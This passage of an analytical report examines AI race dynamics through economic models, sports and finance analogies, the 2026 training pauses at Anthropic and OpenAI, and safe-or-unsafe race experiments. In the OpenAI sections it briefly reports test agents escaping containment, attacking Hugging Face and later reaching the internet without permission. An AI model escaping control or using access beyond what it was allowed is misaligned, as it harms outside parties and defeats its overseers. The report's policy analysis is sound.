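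Genakos and Pagliero also found that athletes took more risk when many others had similar scores. This supports the idea that close rivals take risks too, although a contest with many competitors and three medals is quite unlike a race between two firms.

Like the weightlifters, American football teams gambled most when they were behind but still had a chance. On fourth down, a team has one last attempt to gain the required distance, but it usually kicks the ball away because a failed attempt would give the other team the ball on the spot. Vanderbilt University's *what fourth down decisions reveal about deadlines and risk* (2011) reports that teams were more likely to make the attempt the further behind they were, especially late in the game. But teams trailing by more than about three touchdowns became less likely to try it as time ran out.

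### Fund managers and banks

Mutual fund managers compete on their annual results, which influence how much new money investors give them. Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, studied 334 growth funds from 1976 to 1991. Funds that were behind at mid-year tended to increase their volatility more over the rest of the year than funds that were ahead.

Later evidence only partly supports the theory. *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (2024) used daily returns, which measure risk over short periods more precisely. Compared with funds in the middle, those leading at the end of June cut their annualised volatility by 0.421%, as the theory predicts. But trailing funds cut theirs too, by 0.337%. The paper also cites Busse, who in 2001 found no evidence of increased risk-taking. Funds therefore provide better evidence that leaders become cautious than that laggards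 take more risk, possibly because trailing managers fear being fired after a worse result more than they hope to come first.

Banks can gamble because they are close to failure, even if no particular rival is ahead of them. For example, a bank might owe its depositors 98 and have 100 to lend. Safe loans will return 100. Risky loans will return either 110 or 90 with equal probability, so they also average 100. The owners keep 2 if the bank makes safe loans. If it makes risky ones, they keep 12 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 6, because deposit insurance covers the shortfall when the bank fails.

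The owners prefer safe loans if the bank has a valuable enough charter, meaning a licence to operate that will bring in future profits as long as the bank survives. If the charter is worth 20, safe loans are worth 22 to the owners and risky loans only 16. In this example, they prefer safe loans whenever the charter is worth more than 8.

In 1990, the economist Michael Keeley found that large American banks with higher market values relative to their assets, a sign of a valuable charter, held more capital. They also paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that lenders considered them safer. Keeley argued that growing competition had reduced the value of charters and so encouraged banks to take more risk. A profitable AI developer has a similar reason for caution, since it could lose its existing business after an accident, while a laggard that is running out of money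 has much less to lose.

### Who pays when a gamble fails

Like these competitors, AI developers can see public rankings, and a high rank brings customers and investment. But a football game ends after an hour of play and a fund's results are compared every December, while a laggard in AI can wait for a better opportunity for as long as its money lasts. It therefore has less reason to make a desperate bet now, unless it thinks the race is nearly over.

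AI development differs from other contests most in the harm it can do to other people. A weightlifter who attempts too much just fails the lift. Banks and funds can lose other people's money, but their losses are easier to measure and insure than those from a dangerous AI system. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models research that can cause a disaster for every competitor, and contrasts this with economists' earlier models of research races. Experiments framed as AI races, such as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, add a danger to the risky choice, but it falls on the player who makes that choice.

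In the example at the start of this section, the wide project raises the laggard's chance of winning from 0% to 25% against a leader that plays safe. Suppose the project could also cause a disaster. The laggard would accept up to 25 percentage points of added risk if it stood to lose as much as the prize is worth, but only 2.5 points if it stood to lose ten times as much. Harm to outsiders would not change its choice if it never had to pay for that harm.

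## When a laggard deploys before it understands the technology

A laggard that deploys now gives up the chance to learn more about the technology first. New technologies are often most dangerous before their makers have found the flaws, so a developer that waits may be able to deploy at much lower risk, though a rival may win in the meantime.

Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe model this choice with rival states in mind in their 2022 draft, *Safety Not Guaranteed: International Races for Risky Technologies*. Their opening example is the atomic bomb. In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller realised that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. His calculations were flawed, but physicists on the project still worried about a catastrophe until the first test in 1945, which they carried out anyway. The draft does not seem to have appeared in a journal, as Fudenberg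 and Koh still cited it as a working paper in September 2026.

### Three levels of knowledge

Two rivals each have a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. In the most relevant case here, the leader starts at level 2 and the laggard at level 1. At the end of each period, each rival has the same fixed chance of moving up a level, whatever the other does, so the laggard can catch up by luck.

In each period, the rivals see each other's level and then simultaneously decide whether to wait or deploy. A developer at level 2 can deploy the strongest version it can build (full deployment) or a weaker version it understands better (cautious deployment). A developer at level 1 has only one version, which is as powerful as the level-2 developer's weaker version but more dangerous because the laggard is working at the limit of its knowledge. A developer that reaches level 3 has mastered the technology and can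 win without risk.

Two versions of a technology may differ only in how people use it. President Eisenhower let American commanders in Europe respond to a Soviet invasion with nuclear weapons without asking him first. This improved their chances of stopping an invasion, but also raised the risk that somebody would start a nuclear war by mistake.

A deployment can win the race, cause a disaster for both rivals, or fail harmlessly, in which case the race continues. If both rivals deploy, the stronger version goes first, and chance decides the order if they are equally strong. Winning is worth 0, losing −*e* and a disaster −1, where *e* is enmity. These are the payoffs from Armstrong and colleagues' model, each lowered by 1.

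In the paper's main example, full deployment carries a disaster risk of 0.11 and cautious deployment carries a risk of 0.01. The table uses a 14% chance that a weak version ends the race, by victory or disaster, each time a developer tries it. The model's other conditions require this chance to be between 11% and 15%.

| What a developer deploys | Wins | Causes a disaster | Fails harmlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
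| Laggard's only version | 3% | 11% | 86% |
| Level-2 developer's weaker version | 13% | 1% | 86% |
| Level-2 developer's strongest version | 14% | 11% | 75% |

### When a gap is more dangerous than a tie

Let *q* be the chance that a weak version ends the race, *c* the disaster risk of cautious deployment and *f* that of full deployment. *Safety Not Guaranteed* shows that the danger depends on *e* times *q*:

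- If *eq* is above a threshold, the race is more dangerous when one rival is behind than when they are level.
- If *eq* is between 2*c* and that threshold, the race is more dangerous when they are level.
- If *eq* is 2*c* or less, nobody deploys before mastering the technology, and there is no danger in either position.

The lower limit comes from the choice that level rivals face. If both wait until one of them masters the technology, each has an even chance of losing, and so an expected loss of *e*/2. A cautious deployment has a chance *q* of ending the race, which reduces the expected loss by *qe*/2, but it adds a disaster risk of *c*. It is therefore worthwhile if *eq* is greater than 2*c*.

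A laggard makes a similar comparison, but both sides are larger. If it waits while the leader deploys, it will almost certainly lose, so its expected loss is close to *e*. The only version it can deploy carries the higher risk, *f*. It therefore deploys when *eq* is greater than roughly *f*. The paper proves only that the threshold in its example is between 0.02 and 0.15, but solving the model with the example's numbers gives about 0.11, the same as *f*.

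The table shows the solution for four levels of enmity when *q* is 0.14. Each rival has a 1% chance per period of learning enough to move up a level, as in the paper's example. The last two columns give the chance that the race ends in disaster.

| Enmity | What happens while one rival is behind | Risk if one starts behind | Risk if they start level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Both wait | 0% | 0% |
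| 0.15 | Both wait | 3.4% | 6.8% |
| 0.50 | Leader deploys cautiously, laggard waits | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| 0.90 | Leader deploys cautiously, laggard deploys its only version | 41% | 6.8% |

Level rivals deploy cautiously in every row except the first. At an enmity of 0.15, a race with a gap is safer than a level race because the leader may master the technology before the laggard catches up.

For most of the middle range, however, a tie is barely more dangerous. At an enmity of 0.5, the difference is less than a tenth of a percentage point. About one in fourteen of the deployments that end the race is a disaster whether one developer or two deploy cautiously, so a second cautious developer mainly makes the race end sooner. But a laggard that deploys raises the risk sixfold.

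Where the model has several equilibria, these figures all describe the one with the lowest risk, so the risk could be higher if rivals expect the worst of each other. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found that these expectations matter most when the temptation to cut safety is moderate, because rivals then hold back only if they expect each other to do the same.

### Three kinds of laggard

A laggard that is too far behind waits because its technology would probably achieve nothing, which the model represents as a low *q*. If its weak version would end the race only 11% of the time, the laggard would rarely win by deploying it, so it would wait even if it strongly wanted to avoid losing.

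A laggard is dangerous when its technology is good enough to win occasionally, but it expects to lose if it waits and minds losing a great deal. At an enmity of 0.9, a laggard that waits has a 2.5% chance of winning, and otherwise the leader almost always wins safely. Deploying raises the laggard's chance of winning to 11%, but it also raises the risk of disaster from 7% to 41%. The laggard takes that risk even though its expected payoff improves only from −0.88 to −0.84.

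The laggard becomes careful once it catches up. It now has an even chance of beating its rival, and it can get the same performance from a version that carries a 1% risk instead of an 11% risk. The total risk falls back to about 7%.

This explains why two apparently opposite policies could both help with a frustrated laggard. Outsiders could help it catch up, so that it no longer needed to be reckless, or help the leader pull so far ahead that the laggard gave up. But a little help could turn a hopeless laggard into a frustrated one. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe therefore prefer lowering enmity where possible, since in their model less enmity never raises the risk. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) also consider pacts in which the leader shares some of its knowledge with a laggard that agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology.

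### Why the leader may hurry

A reckless laggard gives the leader a reason to deploy sooner. If the leader in the example held back while the laggard kept deploying, the race would have a 70% chance of ending in disaster. If the leader deployed cautiously instead, the chance would fall to 41%, because the leader would often win before the laggard's technology did any harm.

This is preemption, partly to prevent an accident. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe compare it to a state attacking first because it expects its rival to become more dangerous later. In other cases, the leader may prefer full deployment, because its first attempt then uses a stronger version, which is more likely to end the race. A leader could therefore cut safety because a laggard has already done so, even when its lead is otherwise secure.

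The leader may hurry for no good reason if it wrongly thinks a cautious laggard is about to deploy something dangerous. The model leaves out this mistake because its rivals know each other's level and correctly predict each other's choices.

### How safer technology can raise the total risk

When a technology becomes safer, each deployment is less likely to cause a disaster, but more developers may deploy it or choose a stronger version. This response is called risk compensation.

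A second example in *Safety Not Guaranteed* shows how large it can be. The technology works much better here, with a weak version ending the race half the time and a strong one 95% of the time. Cautious deployment carries a 5% risk, enmity is 0.3, and each rival has a 25% chance per period of moving up a level. The table gives the model's solution for a race that starts with a leader and a laggard.

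| Risk of full deployment | What the rivals do | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Both wait, then deploy cautiously if they become level | 3.7% |
| 18% | Leader deploys cautiously and laggard waits; both deploy fully if they become level | 9.4% |
| 16% | Both always deploy fully | 17.1% |
| 10% | Both always deploy fully | 10.7% |

If researchers cut the risk of full deployment from 25% to 16%, the total risk rises from 3.7% to 17.1%. Once both rivals always deploy fully, further improvements lower the total risk, because the rivals can't respond by deploying less cautiously. But even if full deployment became as safe as cautious deployment, the total risk would be 5.3%, still higher than the 3.7% when full deployment was too dangerous for anyone to try.

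The same improvement lowers the total risk when enmity is higher. If enmity is 0.6, both rivals already deploy fully when doing so carries a 25% risk, and the total risk is 26.7%. Reducing the risk of full deployment to 16% can't lead them to do anything more dangerous, so the total falls to 17.1%. Safety research is therefore more likely to backfire between moderately hostile rivals, who were holding back, than between bitter ones, who were already deploying fully.

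Stafford, Trager and Dafoe give the example of fully autonomous weapons. The major military powers have held back from fielding them, partly because they fear the weapons would kill civilians or escalate a crisis by accident. If the weapons became somewhat more reliable, governments might decide they were safe enough to field, even though a serious risk remained. One remedy is to share the results of safety research only once they add up to a large improvement. Another is to make a weaker version safer, so that developers have a better alternative to the strongest one.

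The argument applies only to safety research that makes the most dangerous version more attractive to use, and only to developers who were holding back because of its danger. If a developer was going to launch its strongest model anyway, better safeguards would reduce the risk. Detecting danger sooner might also make a developer more cautious. The argument leaves out this effect because its theoretical model assumes that developers already know exactly how risky each version is.

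### Private risk, more rivals and no safe finish

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe also consider technologies that mainly harm whoever deploys them. For example, when the US military rushed from biplanes to jets during the Second World War, aviation accidents in the United States killed more than 15,000 people. When the risk is private in this way, the leader no longer needs to hurry to protect itself from the laggard's accidents. But the laggard still has a reason to gamble, and the main results about gaps and risk compensation still hold.

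This makes the model easier to compare with *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, in which the danger was also private. In that experiment, a player's accumulated risk mattered only if the player won or tied, so a losing player faced no penalty for recklessness. In the model, a developer can cause a disaster without winning, which should make a laggard more careful than a player in the experiment.

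With three rivals, the safest arrangement depends on enmity and on how well the weak technology works. When either is fairly low, the race is safest with one leader and two laggards, and when both are high, with all three level. In between, two leaders and one laggard can be safest. A regulator therefore couldn't tell whether the race was becoming more dangerous just by counting the developers close to the front.

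The main model also assumes that a developer will eventually master the technology completely, which gives it a strong reason to wait. In another version, level 3 is more powerful than level 2 but no safer when a developer deploys at the limit of its knowledge. This version also allows a gap of two levels, which is more dangerous than a small gap or a tie when enmity and the performance of weak technology are both high, but the safest of the three when either is low. A frustrated laggard can therefore be dangerous even when it is far behind in knowledge, as long as its technology can still win.

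### Whether a laggard can win from behind

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, the leader's safety equals gap/*e*, so it rises with the gap, and level races are the most dangerous. The results differ mainly because the laggard in this model always loses, so its recklessness adds no risk of its own.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, either rival can end the race by deploying, even if the other knows more. A laggard can win with inferior technology because the leader has not yet succeeded. The laggard can also cause a disaster without winning. When it gets a try, its chance of success does not depend on how far ahead the leader is. If it could not end the race from behind, it would have no reason to deploy before catching up.

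The right assumption for AI depends on what developers are competing to win. If customers choose the best model, a laggard can't win by launching an inferior one early, so the first assumption fits better. If the prize goes to whoever first uses AI to achieve something irreversible, such as a decisive military advantage, an inferior system might be enough. A laggard might also cause a disaster with a system that had no chance of winning, for instance by releasing a dangerous model that criminals could copy.

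In Armstrong and colleagues' model, greater capability lets a team take more safety precautions and still win. In this one, greater knowledge also makes a given level of performance safer. A laggard becomes safer in this sense if it catches up by learning how its technology works, but it might not if it copies a leader's AI model without learning what the leader knows about that model's dangers.

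Stafford, Trager and Dafoe did not model a race that ends when the laggard gives up, as Hörner's endless race may, but they expect it to follow a third pattern. Developers would probably cut safety most at the gap where the laggard is close to quitting, because a little extra speed could then decide whether the race continues.

### How much AI companies mind losing

In the first example, a laggard deploys only if its enmity is very high. Even if *q* is close to its upper limit of 0.15, enmity must be above about 0.74. States at war might feel this much enmity, but it is less clear that companies do.

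A company that cares only about profit can have high enmity without being hostile to its rival. If losing the race would bankrupt it, then losing is as bad for it as a disaster that ends both companies' profits, and its enmity is 1. If winning would be worth 100 and the loser could still earn 40, its enmity is 0.6. According to Pejic, OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was about 59% of Anthropic's, which would imply an enmity of about 0.4 if profits were permanently split in the same ratio. Developers that expect the winner to take nearly everything would have much higher enmity.

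Whether an enmity of 0.4 is enough depends on the technology. A laggard will deploy if, roughly, *eq* > *f*, or equivalently *e* > *f*/*q*, where *f*/*q* is the share of its race-ending deployments that are disasters. In the first example that share is 79%, so only a laggard that hates losing would take the risk. If it were 10%, an enmity just above 0.1 could be enough. But level rivals might then deploy their strongest versions too, so the laggard would not necessarily be the main danger.

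Public statements from AI companies give only weak evidence about enmity. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to slow down so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. This suggests that they regard a shared disaster as worse than a slower race. But it is not evidence of how they would feel about a rival's safe victory, because a slowdown that applied to everyone would not require any of them to let a rival win and would let a leader keep its lead.

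Fudenberg and Koh note that an obstacle remains, because each company may think that a rival will press ahead if it slows down. Whether a developer is willing to stand aside for a safer rival would be much better evidence of its enmity than whether it supports a pause that also binds its competitors.

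## What a secure leader does with its lead

A secure leader can use its lead to improve safety, as the leader does in Armstrong and colleagues' model. It might also grow careless, or keep racing to get too far ahead for rivals to catch up, as the leader does in Hörner's model of an endless race.

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a leading company can raise its rivals' standards, though he accepts that being ahead accelerates the whole field. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in that practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's racing induces others to race, and that it could set the same example from second place. Amodei agrees that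 a company that is behind can set an example, but says the effect is weaker. Either way, the effect depends on rivals being close enough to compete for the same staff, so it would probably weaken if one company pulled far ahead.

### A race against safety research

Fudenberg and Koh ask when a leader that cares only about profit would slow down. In their model, two firms each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds, so a lead of 0.5 is six months of full-speed development if time is measured in years.

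Safety research raises the level of capability that people can handle safely at a fixed rate, *g*, which is slower than the rate at which a racing firm's capability grows. Once the more capable firm is beyond this threshold, there is a yearly risk, λ, of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. This risk may grow as the firm gets further beyond the threshold. Pausing does not remove the risk at once, because the system stays dangerous until safety research catches up.

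Each firm's yearly profit is proportional to

exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability),

where α is greater than β. If both firms race, both their profits therefore grow at a rate of α − β. Development costs nothing in the model, so the only reason to slow down is the danger.

In the equilibrium with pacing, a firm that is behind always races. A leader below the threshold races up to it, then may slow to *g*, the speed of safety research, and let the rival catch up. A leader beyond the threshold may pause at once, or race a little further first if the extra profit is worth the extra risk. If the rival catches up before safety research does, both firms wait for the threshold to reach them and then advance at speed *g*.

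The follower has a good reason to hurry. The leader gives up growth while it waits, so waiting becomes less attractive the longer the follower takes.

### A leader six months ahead

Suppose, as in the earlier example of pacing, that profits grow by 4% a year if both firms race and that safety research advances at half the speed of racing (*g* = 0.5). Let α be 8%, β 4% and the discount rate, *r*, 12%. These numbers have the same proportions as one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples. For simplicity, let λ be the same at any distance beyond the threshold.

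A leader is exactly at the threshold, six months ahead of its rival. Its options have these values, in years of current profit:

- If both firms race for ever, the leader gets 1/(*r* − α + β + λ), or 1/(0.08 + λ).
- If the leader slows to half speed, the rival takes a year to draw level. The leader's profit stays flat during that year, because its own progress adds 4% and its rival's takes away 4%. The year is worth 0.94, and whatever follows counts for 0.887 of its value at the time.
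- If both firms then pace for ever, what follows is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)), or 10. If both race instead, it is worth 1/(0.08 + λ).

| Yearly risk beyond the threshold | Leader races on | Leader slows, then both pace | Leader slows, then both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11.1 | 9.8 | 10.8 |
| 3% | 9.1 | 9.8 | 9.0 |
| 5% | 7.7 | 9.8 | 7.8 |

When the risk is 1%, the leader does best by continuing to race, whatever its rival would do later. At 3%, slowing down is better only if the rival will also hold back once it catches up. At 5%, slowing down is better even if the rival never holds back, because a year without danger is worth more than the lost lead.

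The boundaries between these cases are (1 − *g*)(α − β), which is 2% here, and (1 − *g*)α, which is 4%. They also divide the three ranges of danger described earlier. Only racing can last below 2%, only pacing can last above 4%, and either can last in between. In the middle range, a threat can also sustain joint pacing. If each firm would respond to any departure from pacing by racing for ever, joint pacing lasts whenever both firms prefer it to a race.

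In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a longer lead can make the leader less willing to slow down, because more capability always brings more profit. With a 3% risk, a leader more than about 3.3 years ahead would do better to keep racing, even if it knew that its rival would pace once level. It would have to wait more than six years for the rival to catch up, with no growth in profit. Armstrong and colleagues' model gives the opposite result because its leader only needs to stay in front to collect a fixed prize.

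A leader that is too far beyond the threshold doesn't pause either. With a 3% risk and a six-month lead, it pauses only if its capabilities exceed what safety research can handle by less than about ten months of racing. If the gap is larger, waiting would expose it to danger for so long that it prefers to keep growing.

Faster safety research favours pacing. If it advanced at three quarters of racing speed instead of half, the boundaries would fall to 1% and 2%, so a 3% risk would rule out universal racing. This effect is limited when the risk grows with distance from the threshold, because faster safety research also keeps racing firms closer to it. If the risk grows slowly enough, racing remains an equilibrium however fast safety research becomes.

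Impatient firms are more inclined to race, but only if the risk grows over time. Suppose the risk starts at zero and rises by half a percentage point with each year of racing. Firms that discount the future at 12% a year would treat this like a constant risk of 3.5%, which is high enough for pacing to be possible. Firms that discount it at 30% would treat it like a constant risk of only 1.7%, so they race. A developer that urgently needs revenue may therefore be less willing to hold back than one with plenty of money.

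The model can't show whether secure leaders grow careless, because it includes no way for a leader to neglect safety research or to use its lead to speed that research up.

### When progress is hidden

Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while. For example, if a firm can keep a model secret for six months before deploying it, and safety research advances at half speed, racing in secret gains it a lasting three-month lead.

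Whether that is worth doing depends on the risk. In the example above, with a 3% risk, a firm gains from cheating only if it can hide its models for more than about 6.6 years. With a 2.1% risk, about six months is enough. Above 4%, pacing can continue no matter how long models stay hidden. A few months of secrecy therefore undermines restraint only where the case for restraint was already weak. Firms can shorten the time models stay hidden by revealing internal progress, for instance to outside evaluators.

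This version assumes that a hidden model is harmless until its developer deploys it. But in July 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI test broke out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which contradicts that assumption. If unreleased models are dangerous too, racing in secret should be less tempting, because a firm would take on the danger before it earned anything.

### Anthropic's delay

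In November 2026, Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining (the first and usually largest stage of training) by at least six weeks, to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation that Anthropic wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights (its trained parameters) and its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. No incident had prompted the delay, and Amodei said that Anthropic would extend it if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

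Anthropic was not a secure leader, and Amodei didn't say it was. He wrote that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. For that reason, he called a six-week delay very substantial.

Losing six weeks matters less when there is more luck in the race. In the simple calculation used earlier, it cuts a level developer's chance of winning from 50% to 35% if *w* is ten weeks, but only to 47% if *w* is 13 months.

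Anthropic's real loss may be much smaller, because it did not stop its other research. The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although it thinks its model slightly understates the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Presumably a run that starts later can use what researchers discover in the meantime. If Anthropic lost only three days, a level developer's chance of winning would fall by about one percentage point even with a *w* of ten weeks.

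That estimate measures how much later dangerous capabilities arrive, which was not the main purpose of the delay. Six weeks of security work could make a model much harder to steal without noticeably delaying its arrival. Outsiders can't yet tell whether the work made this model harder to steal.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. The wait is shorter than a six-week delay, but it would apply to every such model. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic continued this throughout the period of rapid AI progress, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland estimates that this would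 postpone the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months, with wide uncertainty.

Even a leader that devotes its whole lead to safety can slow down only for as long as that lead lasts. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, this would mean a low *g*, which makes pacing harder to sustain.

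### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI slowed its model development in 2026 in response to problems that had already appeared. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 18 August, attributes the slowdown mainly to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. The company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when the paper came out.

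OpenAI continued smaller training runs and tests, and prioritized safety and alignment work when moving to more secure systems. It estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered, and reported that the new precautions caused long delays to frontier research.

The pause did not stop OpenAI from launching a new model soon afterwards. Yicai (2026), a Chinese financial news outlet, reported that Sam Altman still expected new models soon and thought the pause would affect later releases. By early September, OpenAI had begun rolling out GPT-6 Astra, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* states that the company delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened safeguards. The largest run may have been delayed more, but Wallstreetcn (2026), another Chinese financial news site, reported that executives would not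 estimate how long the new safety procedures would delay the company.

A second pause followed in September, when OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that an agent under test had again reached the internet without permission, despite the improvements OpenAI had announced in August. An OpenAI safety lead wrote that the company had also stopped running its most capable models until it had secured its systems further.

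OpenAI did not have a secure lead when it paused. It did not discuss its position against rivals in its August statement, but it was clearly behind Anthropic commercially. Yicai reports second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion for OpenAI and more than $11.5 billion for Anthropic, and says investors were disappointed. OpenAI's willingness to pause is evidence against the claim that a company under pressure never slows down. But the pauses may show only that a visible accident can outweigh the pressure to race, and they are little evidence of whether OpenAI would have slowed down without one.

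Both companies were close to the front when they slowed down, which fits the prediction that level firms may pace when the danger is high enough. But they slowed down separately, and neither held its capabilities fixed while safety research caught up. No developer in 2026 had a long enough lead to test how a secure leader behaves.

### Who gains from a pause

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has paused for safety or for its own convenience, and some readers doubted that Anthropic had given up anything. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining one generation of models and would now spend its computing power on the later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. The announcement also came less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut, when a reputation for responsibility may have been especially valuable. Yicai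 relays a similar suspicion about OpenAI, that companies might use safety pauses to explain away training runs that had gone badly.

Other commenters replied that a false claim this public would invite a whistleblower, and that Anthropic would be throwing away trust for a very small gain. These are reasonable arguments against Anthropic having invented the delay, but they are less effective against the suspicion that the delay was real and Anthropic gave up little by it.

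One commenter defended Anthropic's refusal to stop altogether, arguing that if things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic develops advanced AI first, and a 60% chance when somebody else does, then stopping alone makes the world less safe. This argument for a leader to keep racing depends entirely on the leader's judgement of its own safety, and a rival that rates its own safety as highly will reach the same conclusion.

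Companies may be more willing to slow down if their competitors have to as well. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action by the leading developers, combined with government measures that change their incentives. But a shared slowdown may suit the leading company. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits.

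The example above gives some support to the critics. Suppose the risk is 3% and a rule limits both firms to the speed of safety research from the start, so the leader keeps its six-month lead. Each firm's future profits are then worth 10 years of its own current profit. If the leader instead slowed down voluntarily and let its rival catch up, the leader's future profits would be worth 9.8 years and the rival's 10.4, so the rule favours the leader. But if both raced, each firm's future profits would be worth only 9.1 years, so even the rival would be better off with the rule than with a race.

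The criticism applies more to Amodei's proposed legislation than to Anthropic's own delay, because the delay gives rivals a chance to catch up. The model can't be used to test whether a rule for all firms would also keep newcomers out or raise prices, because it includes only two firms and no customers.

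## Experiments in which people and AI models race

A company cannot rerun a race from a different position, so nobody can tell how a leader would have behaved as a laggard. Researchers can learn a little about this by having people or AI models play a simplified race many times. Two studies published in 2026 do this with a game that The Anh Han and colleagues introduced in *To regulate or not*.

### The safe-or-unsafe game

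Two developers race towards a large prize, and in every round each plays either Safe or Unsafe. A developer that plays Safe pays for precautions and advances at a speed of 1, while one that plays Unsafe pays nothing and advances faster, at 1.5 in the main example. Each round also brings in a little income, which the two share in proportion to their speed. A developer that always plays Unsafe has a probability *r* of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned, and playing Unsafe only half the time halves that probability.

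Han and colleagues simulate a population of players who tend to copy whoever earns more. In a short race, the prize matters far more than the income along the way. The table shows what each strategy earns per round in such a race, if the prize is worth 1 for each round of a safe race. An unsafe winner needs only two thirds as many rounds, so its prize is worth 1.5 per round before allowing for setbacks.

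| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always unsafe | 1.5 × (1 − *r*) | 0.75 × (1 − *r*) |

Two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones if *r* is above 33%. But safe play takes over the population only if it earns more than unsafe play against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals, which requires *r* above 78%. Between 33% and 78%, the theory predicts that developers will play Unsafe, even though they would all be better off if everyone played Safe.

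With five developers, the upper limit rises from 78% to 94%, because it becomes more likely that at least one plays Unsafe and wins. If the setback also hits the rival, neither limit changes in a short race, because a safe developer that has lost to an unsafe one has almost nothing left to lose.

In a long race, the income from each round matters more than the prize. A player who starts with Safe and then copies its rival's last move can outcompete one who always plays unsafe once *r* exceeds 25%, even if nobody detects unsafe work. With the same numbers, two unsafe players earn more than two safe ones until *r* reaches 50%, so when *r* is between 25% and 50%, players are more careful than is good for them.

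Who competes with whom also affects safety. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* simulates players who each race only some of the others. Unsafe play barely changed when the players were arranged in a regular grid, but it fell under most conditions when a few players had a great many competitors and the rest had few.

The theory predicts how common unsafe play will be, but not whether it will come from leaders or laggards, because none of the strategies depends on who is ahead. People playing the game can see the gap and respond to it.

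### 338 people in pairs

Elias Fernández Domingos and Han turned the game into an online experiment, which they published in July 2026. According to their paper's title, falling behind drives unsafe development.

The study analysed the choices of 338 paid volunteers, each of whom played a technology company racing against one other player. A Safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an Unsafe choice 1.5 steps. Every race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Players could see each other's progress, earnings and previous move. Whoever had gone further at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize equally.

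Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum probability of 10%, 60% or 90%. The table shows a player's expected earnings, in units, over a race of average length (nine rounds).

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
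|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At the 60% and 90% risk levels, a player facing a safe rival would do worse by switching to Unsafe for the whole race. But if the rival kept playing Safe, a single unsafe move in nine rounds would win the race by half a step, with at most a 10% chance of a setback. Even at the highest risk level, a player who made that one move would earn about 99 units on average, compared with 59 for playing Safe throughout.

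### The planned tests found nothing

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main hypotheses before collecting the data. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. After the first round, people chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups (p = 0.84).

The experiment also tested whether people who like risk play Unsafe more. Before the race, each participant chose one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed payment to a coin toss between almost nothing and a large sum. Participants' choices did not predict how they played.

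The experimenters added the 10% group later, after people did not behave as the original model predicted. That group chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference from the other groups was barely significant, and it disappeared in an analysis that allowed for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. The groups also played in different months, and South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group but only 23% of the 60% group.

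People therefore responded much less to risk than the theory predicts. An updated version of the theory adds players who open with Unsafe and then copy their rival. When simulated players make few random errors, this version predicts about 99% unsafe play at the lowest risk level, 98% at the middle one and 2% at the highest.

### Responses to the rival and to the gap

The findings about rivals and position come from exploratory analysis, which the experimenters had not planned. Such findings are weaker evidence, because a researcher who looks for many patterns will find some by chance.

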